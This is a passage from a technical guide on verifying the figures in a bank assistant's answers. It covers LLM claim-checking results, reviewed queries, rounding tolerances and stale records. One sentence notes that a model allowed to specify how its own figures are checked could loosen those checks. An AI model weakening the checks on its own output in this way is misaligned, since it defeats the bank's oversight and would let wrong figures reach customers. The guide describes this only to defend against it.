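GPT-5-mini recognised nearly all the false claims, but it also called many other claims false. Going by the percentages, it gave about 445 "contradicted" verdicts, and roughly 128 of them were wrong. More than half of the wrong verdicts were on true claims, and the rest were on claims the database could not settle. A check that relied on this model would have rejected about a quarter of the correct claims.

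One in eight of its "true" verdicts was also wrong, which is worse for a release check because those claims would reach the customer. Based on the published percentages, more than half of these errors were on claims for which the database had no evidence. GPT-5-mini gave a definite verdict on 22% of the claims that the database could not settle, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 32%. Some open models made the opposite mistake. Qwen3, for example, answered "not enough information" for about half of the claims that the database could settle.

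The stronger models rarely had trouble with SQL itself. The database ran 93% of GPT-5-mini's queries and 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's without an error. Theologitis and colleagues conclude that the models went wrong in deciding what to calculate. Larger and newer models would probably do better, and a bank's questions are easier than many of these. Even so, a bank should not rely on a model to notice that evidence is missing. Ordinary code can compare the claim with a list of the figures that the database supports, and mark anything not on the list as unverified.

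Some systems put the rule in the model's instructions instead. The prompt in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) requires the verdict "not enough info" whenever the table lacks the necessary data. That is a good rule, but the same prompt tells the model not to let an unverifiable side detail override a supported main claim. A bank that followed this second instruction might release "Your $84.50 payment is due on 3 March, and the late fee is $25" without a record of any late fee. To avoid this, the bank should give each figure its own verdict.

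### "Most" and "largest"

Some derived claims contain no digits. Suppose the customer spent $290.00 of February's $612.40 on groceries and less than $200 in any other category. "Groceries were your largest expense" is true, but "You spent most of your money on groceries" is false, because $290.00 is 47.4% of the total.

The claim that a customer spent "most" of their money on groceries needs a different query from the claim that groceries were their "largest" spending category. To check "most", the software divides the grocery total by all spending and compares the result with 50%. To check "largest", it has to total every category and rank them, because the customer may have spent more on something else.

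*Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates claims into queries. The system distinguishes claims that something is true of at least one record, all records, or a certain number or share of records, as well as claims about rank, and it can combine these types. For example, to check "All McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service", it counts the complaints about poor service at each location, then tests whether every count is at least two.

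Evergreen checks summaries of customer reviews and support conversations, so it also uses a language model to label the text. For the claim that one McDonald's location ranked first for service, its query has five steps:

1. Keep the reviews that mention service.
2. Label each one according to whether it praises the service.
3. Calculate the share of praise for each location.
4. Rank all the locations.
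5. Check that the location in the claim came first.

A location's rank is one more than the number of distinct scores above its own, so locations with equal scores share a rank. Under this rule, groceries would pass as the "largest" expense even if the customer had spent the same on travel. A bank may prefer to reject the claim in that case, but it should decide beforehand. It should also decide beforehand what vague words mean. Lee and colleagues gave the model explicit thresholds, such as at least 10% for "common", so that it did not have to invent them.

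Lee, Han and colleagues tested Evergreen on 32 claims, half of them true, and its best version reached an F1 score of 0.94. An earlier version of their paper reported a perfect score on 16 claims. Both tests are small, and the verdicts used to score them came from Evergreen itself, running hand-written queries with three models voting on each label. A human check of 104 labels matched 98% of them, however.

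Lee and colleagues reviewed every query the model generated and found each one equivalent to the version they had written by hand. They attribute this to the small set of operations the model could use, such as filtering, counting and ranking. The remaining mistakes must therefore have come from later steps, such as labelling the text. In the earlier test, for example, weaker models treated a review that praised bacon and fries separately as praise for "bacon fries".

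Labelling also made Evergreen expensive, at about $5 per claim with Claude Opus 4.6. A bank could skip most of the labelling because its purchase records already include amounts and often categories. But writing the query alone cost five cents and took about ten seconds, which is a long wait for a customer asking about grocery spending.

### When reviewed queries are safer

A bank's programmers can write a small set of queries in advance and have colleagues review them, instead of having a model write each query. The model only chooses a query and fills in details such as the months, or answers "none of these". The login supplies the account. To check "15% less than in January", the model would choose a query called something like `spending_change` and fill in January and February.

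The bank has to decide only once that transfers do not count as spending and that the change is a percentage of the earlier month's spending. The model can't divide by the wrong month or include the $300 transfer, because it does not write the calculation. It can still choose the wrong query or the wrong months, but a programmer can test for those mistakes much more easily than for every possible error in new SQL.

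Giving a model fixed operations does not always make it more accurate than letting it write its own SQL. In *No Trace, No Claim*, Zhang (2026) tested the same model with 13 fixed operations and with free SQL. On questions about college messages, it was 40.8% accurate with the fixed operations and 28.4% with free SQL. On questions about trust ratings among Bitcoin users, it was 30.9% accurate with the fixed operations and 34.0% with free SQL, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang notes that the college questions more often required several steps. The model was small and old, and Zhang had designed the questions together with the operations, which may have favored the operations.

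The greater drawback is limited coverage. Four students who had not seen the list of operations wrote 110 questions about the data, and Zhang's system could express only 10 of them. Adding one feature, the ability to group records or count distinct ones, would have covered another 30. A bank should get better coverage because it is checking its own assistant's sentences. It can tell the assistant to state a derived figure only if a reviewed query exists for it. It can also record the claims that match no query and write new queries for the common ones.

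Zhang also describes an error that could affect any total. A query found 343 records, but the system returned only the first 100, and the model reported 100 as the full count. A bank's assistant would make the same mistake if it added up only the first page of a customer's purchases. Zhang marked incomplete results and carried the mark through every later calculation. This caught all 15 planted errors of this kind, and none were caught without it. A reviewed query should calculate the total inside the database, and the check should refuse any result the database marks as incomplete.

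Zhang's system originally gave 220 answers, 21 of which contained at least one unsupported claim. When it was set to withhold unsupported claims, it gave 199 answers, all free of them. But only 55% of those 199 were correct, because a claim can follow from the query's result even when the query answers the wrong question.

Letting the model write its own queries suits data assistants for analysts, because nobody can list analysts' questions in advance. One safeguard is to generate two queries for the same question and compare them. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) tries to prove that two such queries would give the same answer on any database, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. If the queries can give different answers, at least one is wrong or the question is ambiguous, so the software should withhold the figure. If they always agree, both could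 still be wrong in the same way, for example by counting transfers as spending.

A quick review by a person is also unreliable. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), 20 people who knew SQL each worked on 12 database questions. Those who used a model to write the queries, and could edit them, got 46% right, while those who wrote their own got 64%. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), but the study gives no reason to think that seeing the SQL is enough to catch a model's mistakes.

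The bank should therefore use reviewed queries for answers to customers and treat any derived figure that matches none of them as unverified. A model can still draft new queries, which programmers can test on accounts with known totals before anyone relies on them.

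## Deciding how close a figure must be

Once the software has a reference value, it has to decide whether the assistant's figure agrees with it. The two often differ even when the assistant is right. For example, the assistant wrote "about $1,200" for the customer's available balance of $1,249.17, and 15% for a 14.7% fall in spending. The bank therefore needs a tolerance, which is a limit on how far a figure may lie from its reference value and still pass. A tolerance that is too tight causes false alarms over ordinary rounding, while one that is too wide causes missed errors, where wrong figures pass the check.

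### The half-step rule

The wording of a figure usually shows how finely it was meant. "$84.50" implies a step of one cent, and "$85" a step of one dollar. That step is the figure's stated precision. If *s* is the stated figure, *u* the step and *r* the reference value, the figure passes when

*s* − *u*/2 ≤ *r* ≤ *s* + *u*/2

If "about $1,200" means to the nearest $100, it covers every balance from $1,150 to $1,250. The actual balance of $1,249.17 passes. A balance of $1,251 would fail, because its nearest hundred is $1,300. Rounding to the nearest hundred requires a cutoff somewhere between $1,200 and $1,300, so even balances less than $2 apart can get different results.

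A balance of exactly $1,250.00 is a tie, halfway between $1,200 and $1,300. Many people learn at school to round it up to $1,300. The "ties to even" convention rounds it to $1,200, because 12 is even. The formula above accepts either answer. A bank that always rounds halves up should change the second ≤ to <, so that $1,250.00 no longer passes as "about $1,200".

Ties are rare among balances but common among percentages of small counts. One payment in eight is 12.5%, which Excel's rounding function rounds to 13% and Python's to 12%. If the bank prepares its answers with one function and checks them with the other, it will reject correct figures. It should use the same rounding convention for both steps.

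### What trailing zeros leave open

"$1,200" without "about" is harder to interpret. The two zeros may be real digits, or they may only show that somebody rounded.

| Step | Balances that "$1,200" would cover |
|---|---|
| $1 | $1,199.50 to $1,200.50 |
| $10 | $1,195 to $1,205 |
| $100 | $1,150 to $1,250 |

The customer's $1,249.17 passes only with the widest step. Other wordings are clearer, such as "$1,200.00", which is exact to the cent, and "$1.2k", which normally means the nearest hundred.

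As with ambiguous dates, the check must not try each reading until one matches. The bank should set the steps beforehand instead. For balances, it could use these rules:

1. Without a hedge word such as "about" or "roughly", the figure is exact to the cent. "Your available balance is $1,200" therefore fails.
2. With a hedge word, the last digit that isn't zero sets the step. In "about $1,200" that digit is the 2, so the step is $100. In "about $1,250" it is the 5, so the step is $10.
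3. No step for a balance may exceed $100.

The third rule is needed because a correctly rounded figure can still be badly misleading. Under the second rule alone, "about $1,000" would have a step of $1,000 and would cover everything from $500 to $1,500. A customer with $510 could be told they had "about $1,000", and the answer would pass the check.

### How XBRL records declare their precision

Records can be ambiguous in the same way. If a company's accounts give revenue of 5,000, the reader can't tell from the digits whether the company rounded. XBRL, the format for labelling figures in company accounts, settles this with a property called "decimals". A value of 2 means the figure is accurate to two decimal places, 0 to the nearest whole number, and −3 to the nearest thousand. "Infinity" means the figure is exact.

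In a draft of its rules for checking totals, XBRL International (2022), the body that maintains the format, defines the range of values that a rounded figure could represent. For a figure *v* with decimals *d*, the range is

*v* − 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ to *v* + 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ

This is the half-step rule with *u* = 10⁻ᵈ. A value of 5,000 with decimals of −3 could stand for anything from 4,500 to 5,500. The range includes both ends, so software can use it without knowing how the company rounds ties. The draft also treats a figure as faulty if its digits contradict its declared precision. A company can't give 1,100,000 and declare it rounded to the nearest million, because rounding it that way gives 1,000,000.

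A company sometimes reports one value twice with different rounding, such as 5,000 to the nearest thousand and 5,500 to the nearest hundred. The first figure covers true values from 4,500 to 5,500, and the second covers 5,450 to 5,550. These ranges overlap, so both figures are right if the true value lies between 5,450 and 5,500. A bank could use the same test on an answer that gives a balance as "about $1,200" in one sentence and "$1,249" in another.

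Checking whether two ranges overlap is a suitable test for finding contradictions, but it is too weak for confirming a figure before release. Suppose a statistics office publishes growth of 5.5%, rounded to one decimal place, and the assistant writes "6%". The published figure could stand for anything from 5.45% to 5.55%, and "6%" covers 5.5% to 6.5%. The ranges overlap, but if growth was 5.46%, the correct whole number is 5%. A fail-closed check should pass the assistant's figure only if every value the record could stand for lies within the range of the claim. This rule also rejects claims that are more precise than the record, such as "$5.2 million" when the record holds $5 million to the nearest million.

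### Four matching rules and two faults

Solatorio's Proof-Carrying Numbers, the protocol in which a model tags each figure with a record, has four matching rules. In the table, *s* is the stated figure expressed in the record's unit, and *r* is the reference value.

| Rule | The figure passes if | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | *s* = *r* | $84.50 for $84.50 |
| Rounded to *d* decimal places | round(*s*, *d*) = round(*r*, *d*) | 5.69% for 5.692016…%, with *d* = 2 |
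| Scale alias | *s* × *k* = *r* for some *k* on an approved list | "5K" for 5,000, with *k* = 1,000 |
| Tolerance with a hedge word | \|*s* − *r*\| ≤ max(*δ*, *ρ*\|*r*\|), and the text includes an approved hedge | "About $1,200" for $1,249.17, with *δ* = $50 |

In the last rule, *δ* (delta) is a fixed amount and *ρ* (rho) is a fraction of the reference value. If a policy allows several rules, a figure passes when any one of them accepts it, so adding a rule never makes a passing figure fail. A bank can therefore start with a strict policy and loosen it later, though some of the additional passes may be errors that the check misses.

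Exact matching suits values that the database stores in the same form people state them in, such as cents, counts and dates. It fails with calculated values, which is why Solatorio's demonstration rejected 5.69% for Philippine growth of 5.69201612823412%. It can even reject a correct sum, because most programming languages store decimals as approximate binary fractions. In many of them, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004 instead of 0.3. Software that handles money should therefore store whole cents or use a decimal format.

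Rounding fixes the first problem but introduces another if the check rounds both numbers. With *d* = 0, 5.7 and 6.4 both round to 6, so the check would accept "6.4%" for growth of 5.7%, even though rounding 5.7 can't produce 6.4. Two figures can pass when they are almost a full step apart, while the half-step rule allows a difference of only half a step.

Rounding both sides can also reject a correct figure. If growth was 5.46%, an assistant that writes 5.5% has rounded correctly to one decimal place. But with *d* = 0, the assistant's 5.5 becomes 6 and the database's 5.46 becomes 5, so the two don't match.

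CEDAR, the system that checks articles by writing database queries, avoids both faults. It works out how many digits the author used, rounds only the database's value to that precision, and then requires the two to be equal. Jayasekara and Trummer give the example of a query that returns 3.140. It matches a claim of 3.1 or 3, but not 3.143. With growth of 5.7%, the rule gives these results:

| The assistant writes | Rounding both to whole numbers | Rounding only the database's value |
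|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Passes | Passes |
| 6% | Passes | Passes |
| 6.0% | Passes | Fails |
| 6.4% | Passes | Fails |

"6%" and "6.0%" get different results because "6.0%" implies that growth was between 5.95% and 6.05%. Solatorio's introduction gives reporting 5.7% growth as "6%" as an example of a harmful error, but a later example in the paper accepts it under whole-number rounding. Both treatments are reasonable for different readers, so the publisher should set the coarsest rounding it will accept. Solatorio suggests that agencies could allow rounding to one decimal place for economic growth, in which case "6%" would fail for a recorded 5.7%.

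As written, the scale-alias rule doesn't require the answer to contain "K" or "thousand". If the customer owes $84,500 on a mortgage and the assistant writes "You owe $84.50", the figure passes, because 84.50 × 1,000 = 84,500. The rule also requires an exact match after scaling, so it rejects "$1.2k" for $1,249.17. It is safer for the extractor to convert the scale from the words in the answer and then apply the ordinary rounding rule.

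Solatorio also lets the model specify, in a figure's tag, the policy for checking that figure. A bank should ignore any policy looser than its own rule, because otherwise a model could loosen the checks on its own figures.

### Fixed and percentage tolerances

Some checks ignore how precisely a figure is stated and accept any figure within a margin of the database value. A percentage margin allows a larger error as the amount grows, even though using the same percentage for large and small figures seems fair.

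| Reference value | Error that a 1% tolerance allows |
|---|---|
| $84.50 payment | 85 cents |
| $1,249.17 balance | $12.49 |
| $250,000 mortgage | $2,500 |
| The year 1997 | Almost 20 years |

A borrower who needs $250,000 to pay off a mortgage can't do it with $247,500. A programmer could easily cause the absurd-looking result in the last row by applying one tolerance to every number in an answer.

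Even on the $1,249.17 balance, a 1% margin passes some copying errors. Of the five ways to swap two neighbouring digits, three change the balance by $45 or more and fail. The other two produce $1,241.97 and $1,249.71, which are within the $12.49 margin and pass.

A fixed margin has the opposite weakness. One dollar is negligible on a mortgage but half of a $2 fee. Solatorio's formula takes the larger of the fixed and percentage margins, so a policy of "$1 or 1%" would allow the full dollar on the fee and $2,500 on the mortgage. Taking the larger makes sense for measurements near zero, because 1% of a 0.1% growth rate is only a thousandth of a percentage point. For money, the smaller of the two is better, since it allows two cents on the fee and one dollar on the mortgage.

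A percentage tolerance is ambiguous when the figure being checked is also a percentage. If spending fell by 14.7%, a tolerance of "10%" could mean a tenth of that figure, about 1.5 percentage points, or it could mean ten percentage points, which would accept a claimed fall of 5%. Writing the tolerance in percentage points avoids the confusion.

### "Under", "at least" and ranges

The check should convert wording such as "Your fee is under $50" into an inequality and apply it to the unrounded reference value, rather than test whether the fee is close to $50.

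| Wording | Passes if |
|---|---|
| "under $50", "less than $50" | *r* < 50 |
| "at most $50", "up to $50" | *r* ≤ 50 |
| "over $50", "more than $50" | *r* > 50 |
| "at least $50" | *r* ≥ 50 |
| "between $80 and $90" | 80 ≤ *r* ≤ 90 |

No tolerance should apply when the model states a limit, such as "at most $50". A fee of $50.40 exceeds that limit, although it rounds to $50 and is within 1% of it.

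A language model trained to compare figures can misjudge how close they must be. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to detect altered numbers. They took true claims from fact-checking sites, changed the figures to make the claims false, and trained the model on the results. Its accuracy on such claims rose from 63% to 98%.

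They then tested the model on sentences from Wikipedia whose figures had changed in an edit. The model judged the same claim against the sentence before and after the edit. Its accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 91.0% for the same model without the training. The trained model wrongly confirmed the claim in 31.5% of the pairs, compared with 8.4% for the original. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that something had grossed more than $25 million. Aarnes and Setty conclude that it was testing whether the two amounts were roughly equal. A prompt that warned it about this mistake recovered only about half of the loss. Training on that kind of edit fixed the problem, but ordinary code can evaluate an inequality without training.

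One-sided claims can also be true but unhelpful, such as "You have at least $10 to spend" for a customer with $1,249.17. The bank can limit how far the boundary may lie from the reference value, using the same maximum step as for rounded balances. With a limit of $100, "over $1,200" passes and "over $1,000" fails. The same limit defines "nearly" and "just over", which express both direction and closeness. "Nearly $1,250" passes for $1,249.17, and "just over $1,250" fails.

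### What "about" means to readers and models

Linguists have long observed that people interpret round numbers more loosely than unrounded ones. Someone who hears that a flight costs $400 will not feel misled by a price of $396, but would expect "$403" to be exact. A hedge word makes clear that a figure is approximate. It is reasonable to require one before a rounded balance can pass, because a customer asking about their account balance might otherwise assume that the bank's assistant is giving the exact amount.

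A hedge such as "about" should not loosen the check on a figure that nobody rounded. A percentage tolerance has to be almost 4% to accept "about $1,200" for $1,249.17. But a 4% tolerance also accepts "about $1,294.17", a miscopied balance that is only $45 too high. The half-step rule rejects the miscopied balance because a figure stated to the cent has a step of one cent, whatever word comes before it.

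Language models often make the opposite mistake and reject a figure because it is rounded. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) rounded the figures in true claims, for example changing "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars", and checked by hand that the new versions were valid. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 82.7% of the original claims but only 60.7% of the rounded ones. It accepted 43.9% when a range replaced the figure, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for "25 percent". GPT-5 accepted 76.2% of the originals and 75.3% of the rounded versions. The rewritten claims were a subset of the originals, so the comparison is not exact.

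In their later study, GPT-5.4 Pro accepted 77.0% of correct claims with "about" and 78.1% of the originals, so the wording made little difference to it either. But fine-tuning could bring the weakness back. When Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B on every kind of altered claim except those with "about", it accepted only 54.0% of correct "about" claims, compared with 89.2% when they included those examples. A bank that writes its hedge rules in code doesn't depend on a model's training examples to apply them.

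### Rounding down

The half-step rule allows the same error in both directions, though one direction may do more harm than the other. If the available balance is $1,150.20, "about $1,200" passes, and a customer who then spends $1,200 will overdraw the account by $49.80. The bank should require rounded figures to be at or below the balance for money a customer can spend, and at or above the amount due for money the customer owes.

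Truncation rounds a positive number down by dropping its last digits. XBRL International's draft gives truncated figures a separate range. For a positive figure, the range runs from *v* up to, but not including, *v* + 10⁻ᵈ, so a truncated 5,000 with decimals of −3 stands for at least 5,000 and less than 6,000. Applied to balances with a $100 step, this rule accepts "about $1,200" for $1,249.17 and rejects it for $1,150.20.

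People also truncate ages and periods of time. Most people would say that someone who opened an account four years and eleven months ago has been a customer for "four years", though rounding would give five. The bank should record for each field whether values are rounded or truncated. If the check accepted either method for every field, 5,000 could stand for anything from 4,500 to almost 6,000, a range of one and a half steps.

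### Rounded figures that must add up

Suppose the customer spent $290.00 on groceries, $160.70 on travel and $161.70 in restaurants in February, for a total of $612.40. Rounded to whole dollars, the assistant's answer would be "$290 on groceries, $161 on travel and $162 in restaurants, or $612 in total". Each figure is correctly rounded, but the three parts add up to $613.

Company accounts have the same problem because they often give figures in thousands or millions. XBRL's original check on totals ignored the declared precision and raised warnings over differences like this one. XBRL International finalised newer rules in February 2023 and explains in its guidance that they take the precision into account.

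The method adds the ranges instead of the figures. The low ends of the three categories are $289.50, $160.50 and $161.50, which add up to $611.50. The high ends add up to $614.50. The stated total of $612 covers $611.50 to $612.50, so the ranges overlap and the figures are consistent.

Subtraction widens the range in the same way. Suppose a company reports revenue of $12 million, costs of $7 million and gross profit of $4 million, all to the nearest million. Revenue could be $11.5–12.5 million and costs $6.5–7.5 million. Profit could then be anywhere from 11.5 − 7.5 = $4 million to 12.5 − 6.5 = $6 million, so the stated profit is possible. For example, revenue of $11.6 million and costs of $7.4 million give a profit of $4.2 million, which rounds to $4 million.

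This test weakens as the list grows, since each extra figure widens the range by a full rounding step. The sum of thirty purchases rounded to the dollar could differ from the stated total by $15 without a warning, enough to hide a missing purchase. The bank has the underlying records, so it should check each figure and the total against them separately. The range test is useful mainly when the unrounded values are not available. Since a customer may still notice that the parts don't add up, the assistant should give cents whenever it lists amounts with a total.

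### Why wrong figures tend to be close to right ones

Research on human errors suggests that wrong figures are not usually far from the truth, so a wide tolerance could let them through. Karagiannis, Trummer and colleagues (2019), in *Mining an "Anti-Knowledge Base" from Wikipedia Updates*, collected likely mistakes from the edit history of English Wikipedia. They looked for edits that changed only one number in a sentence, counted how often the old and new sentences appeared elsewhere on the web, and used a statistical model to estimate which edits had corrected an error.

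This produced about 76,000 likely numerical mistakes. In 40% of them, the wrong number differed from the right one by one. Often the number was a year, and the author had given the year before or after the event. Larger differences were less common.

Karagiannis and colleagues warn that their source and method may have biased the results. When they checked samples of the numerical entries by hand, 74% of those from the top thousand and 60% of those from the top twenty thousand were complete, genuine mistakes. Some of the rest may have been updates rather than corrections, as when an author's book count rises from 12 to 13.

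CEDAR uses this finding to judge whether its queries are plausible, but the finding also shows that even a small tolerance can let mistakes through. A check that allowed a difference of one would have passed the 40% of mistakes that were off by one. In one of the listed examples, an editor changed the year the German army adopted a rifle from 1997 to 1995, a difference of only 0.1%.

Language models may make different errors, since most of the wrong prices in Product.ai's shopping study were far off. But a figure that a model takes from the wrong record can be close to the correct one. GPT-6 Astra's figure for ExxonMobil's short-term debt was 1.3% too low, so a 2% tolerance would have passed it.

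A language model's judgment of the difference is no substitute for a narrow tolerance. In Aarnes and Setty's later study, Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning judged 96.7% of claims correctly when the new number differed from the original by more than 100%, but 88.0% when the difference was 10% or less.

A narrow tolerance also rejects very few correct answers when the assistant copies a figure from a record, because a correct copy equals the reference value after ordinary rounding. A wider margin would only pass more wrong answers. If correct figures keep failing because balances change between the answer and the check, the bank should fix the timing of its lookups rather than widen the tolerance.

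### Suggested rules

A rule should be stricter when a wrong figure would do more harm to the person who relies on it. These rules would suit the bank's assistant and similar systems.

| Figure | Suggested rule | Harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | Match to the cent. Allow a rounded figure only with a hedge word, a step of at most $100, and no overstatement of what the customer can spend. | A customer who relies on money that isn't there may overdraw the account and pay a fee. |
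| Prices | Match to the cent in the right currency. Test "under" and "at least" as inequalities, with no margin. | The customer may agree to buy at one price and then have to pay another. |
| Dates | Match the calendar date, with no tolerance. | A payment that arrives one day late is still late. |
| Published statistics | Round only the database's value to the claim's precision, and reject steps coarser than the publisher allows. | Ordinary rounding rarely changes a reader's conclusion, but a wide margin could pass another year's figure. |
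| Percentage changes | Calculate from unrounded amounts, round the result to the claim's precision, and require the same direction. | Half a percentage point seldom matters, but a reversed direction or the wrong starting month could mislead someone planning a budget. |

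## Dealing with records that change or are out of date

On the morning of 1 March, the bank's customer made a $200 purchase, which the bank posted at once. The copy of the accounts made the night before still shows a balance of $1,449.17, so a check against it would reject the correct figure, $1,249.17. The balance in the copy is a stale record, a stored or copied value that no longer matches what it describes.

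### Three times for every figure

Each figure has a time when it was true, a time when the database recorded it, and a time when the user reads it. Suppose a shop raises the price of a kettle from $40 to $45 on 1 March, but an employee enters the new price on 3 March. A customer who asks on 2 March will hear $40 but pay $45, even if the check reads the live database. If the employee instead enters the new price on 25 February and the check uses the latest entry, it will use $45 four days too early.

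To avoid the second mistake, the database can store the dates between which each price applies and the date somebody entered it. Database designers call such a record bitemporal. The check can then look up the price that applies today, provided somebody has entered it.

A bank balance changes more often, and a single purchase can change it in stages. The card payment first reduces the available balance and reaches the ledger balance only when it settles. *Why are my account balance and available balance different?*, a help page from the British building society Nationwide, says this can take up to seven days. *Unanticipated overdraft fee assessment practices* (2022), guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, notes that the available balance also includes deposits the bank has released before they clear.

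The guidance also gives an example of how a correct balance can become misleading by the next day. A customer with $100 makes a $50 card purchase on Monday, which leaves $50 available. On Tuesday, a $120 payment that the customer had authorised earlier goes through, and the bank charges a $34 overdraft fee. The ledger balance is now −$54, and the available balance is −$104 because the card purchase is still pending. The statement "You have $50 available" was true on Monday and should have passed the check, but the balance field could not confirm "You can safely spend $50" because that was a prediction.

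### How copies fall behind

Companies copy their data because reading one central database for every purpose would be slow and could overload it.

| Type of copy | Purpose | Why it falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | Keeps recent results so that software need not fetch them again | It returns the old value until the entry expires or something clears it. |
| Replica | Holds a second copy of the database to share the work | Each change takes time to arrive from the primary database, where the company makes its updates. |
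| Nightly export | Supplies reports and other systems | It misses everything since the last export, which may be two days ago if last night's failed. |
| Search index | Helps the assistant find relevant text | It keeps the old text until software indexes the new version. |

In DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database service, a read immediately after an update may return the old value, but the copies of the data usually agree within seconds. A customer who has just paid a bill is likely to ask about the balance within those few seconds. According to Amazon's *DAX and DynamoDB consistency models*, two programs can also read the same item from DynamoDB's cache at the same moment and get different values.

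Delays also add up. If a cache stores a balance at 9 a.m. from an export made at midnight, the balance is already nine hours old. The software should keep the midnight timestamp with the value, because a 9 a.m. timestamp would make the balance look new.

A check that reads the same stale copy as the model cannot detect that a figure is out of date, because nothing in the value itself shows its age. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies this problem in an experiment where an AI agent inherits one-line notes, each based on a record in an archive. In one version of the test, a newer record replaces an old one. The note is the same in both versions, so the agent can discover the change only by using one of a limited number of requests to look in the archive. A bank's check likewise needs access to a source newer than the model's copy.

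### What models do with outdated information

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a model often will not notice that a record is out of date. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly versions of Wikipedia, turned the changed facts into 96,124 questions, and tested three open models on 10,000 of them. The prompt included the current date and the date of each passage, with an instruction to prioritise the newest information. The table shows results for prompts with one current and two irrelevant passages, and for prompts in which an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones.

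| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave no definite answer. Putting the newest passage first raised the largest model's accuracy to 88.4% but lowered Qwen's to 41.4%, so no single order suited every model. Ouyang and colleagues also adjusted their search engine to favor recent pages. The share of searches with an outdated page in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current page also fell, from 87% to 70%.

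*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested what happens when a store accumulates several versions of each fact, such as the teams a cyclist has ridden for. Ordinary search, which ranks statements by similarity to the question, put an outdated statement first for 53% of the 468 test questions. Murshed then tried two remedies and gave the top five statements to two models.

| Method | Current statement ranked first | Qwen2.5 14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct | Qwen2.5 14B correct, with years shown | GLM-4.6 correct, with years shown |
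|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Put the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Overwrite the old version | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Moving the newer statement to the top made Qwen less accurate, because the old statement was still in the prompt. Either showing the years or overwriting the old statement almost eliminated the problem for both models. But overwriting depends on recognising that two statements describe the same fact. When later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the version that matched exact names ranked the current statement first only 16.9% of the time. A bank can match on account numbers and field names instead.

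Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested a product that marks a value as expired and stops retrieving it when a new value arrives for the same item and property. In four tests with 20 to 30 changed software facts each, a small model that had to answer gave the old value 15–40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0–3% of the time with the product. Yadav wrote both the tests and the product. The changed facts also followed neat templates, so messier text would probably be harder.

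Dates are much less useful when the only document in the prompt is the outdated one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, such as a treatment that doctors no longer recommend. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without a document. Adding an outdated document made a Llama model answer wrongly 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%. These rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their own answer. Newer models are also vulnerable. An outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

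In a separate test of 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date on which the model had to answer. The models changed their answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

These results fit with Murshed's. The model can choose the newer version if the prompt contains two with dates, but if it contains only the old version, the date doesn't show whether a newer one exists. A bank's assistant usually sees a single balance, so adding "retrieved at midnight" to the prompt may not help much. The software should remove expired records before the model reads them and include an end date wherever the database has one.

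### Setting an age limit

Some copies of database records are recent enough to use. To set an age limit for these copies, the bank needs to know how often the figure changes and how often it can accept a wrong one.

Suppose a price changes at random, once every 10 days on average. Divide a day into *n* short intervals, each with a 0.1/*n* chance of a change. The chance of no change all day is (1 − 0.1/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−0.1) as the intervals get shorter. A copy that is one day old is therefore wrong with probability 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. In general, if *a* is the copy's age and *m* is the average time between changes, the probability is

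*p* = 1 − e^(−*a*/*m*)

For a copy one hour old, *a*/*m* is 1/240 and *p* is about 0.4%. Solving for *a* gives the age limit for an acceptable error rate:

*a* = −*m* × ln(1 − *p*)

For small error rates, this is close to *m* × *p*, so a 1% limit gives about a hundredth of the average time between changes.

| Figure | Average time between changes | Age limit for 1% | Age limit for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
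| Overdraft limit | 1 year | 3.7 days | 8.8 hours |
| Price | 10 days | 2 hours 25 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Balance with three transactions a day | 8 hours | 4 minutes 49 seconds | 29 seconds |

These limits apply to the oldest copy the bank will use, and most copies will be newer when somebody asks. With a nightly refresh and questions spread evenly over the day, the price would be wrong 4.8% of the time on average, about half the rate at the end of the day.

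The bank can estimate *m* by checking periodically whether the value has changed. Suppose it checks a price every week and finds a change half the time. Some weeks will have contained two or more changes, so the price changes more often than once every 14 days on average. Solving e^(−7/*m*) = 0.5 gives an average of 10.1 days between changes. Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe (2020) offer three methods in *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* that update such an estimate after every visit, using only whether the page has changed since the last one.

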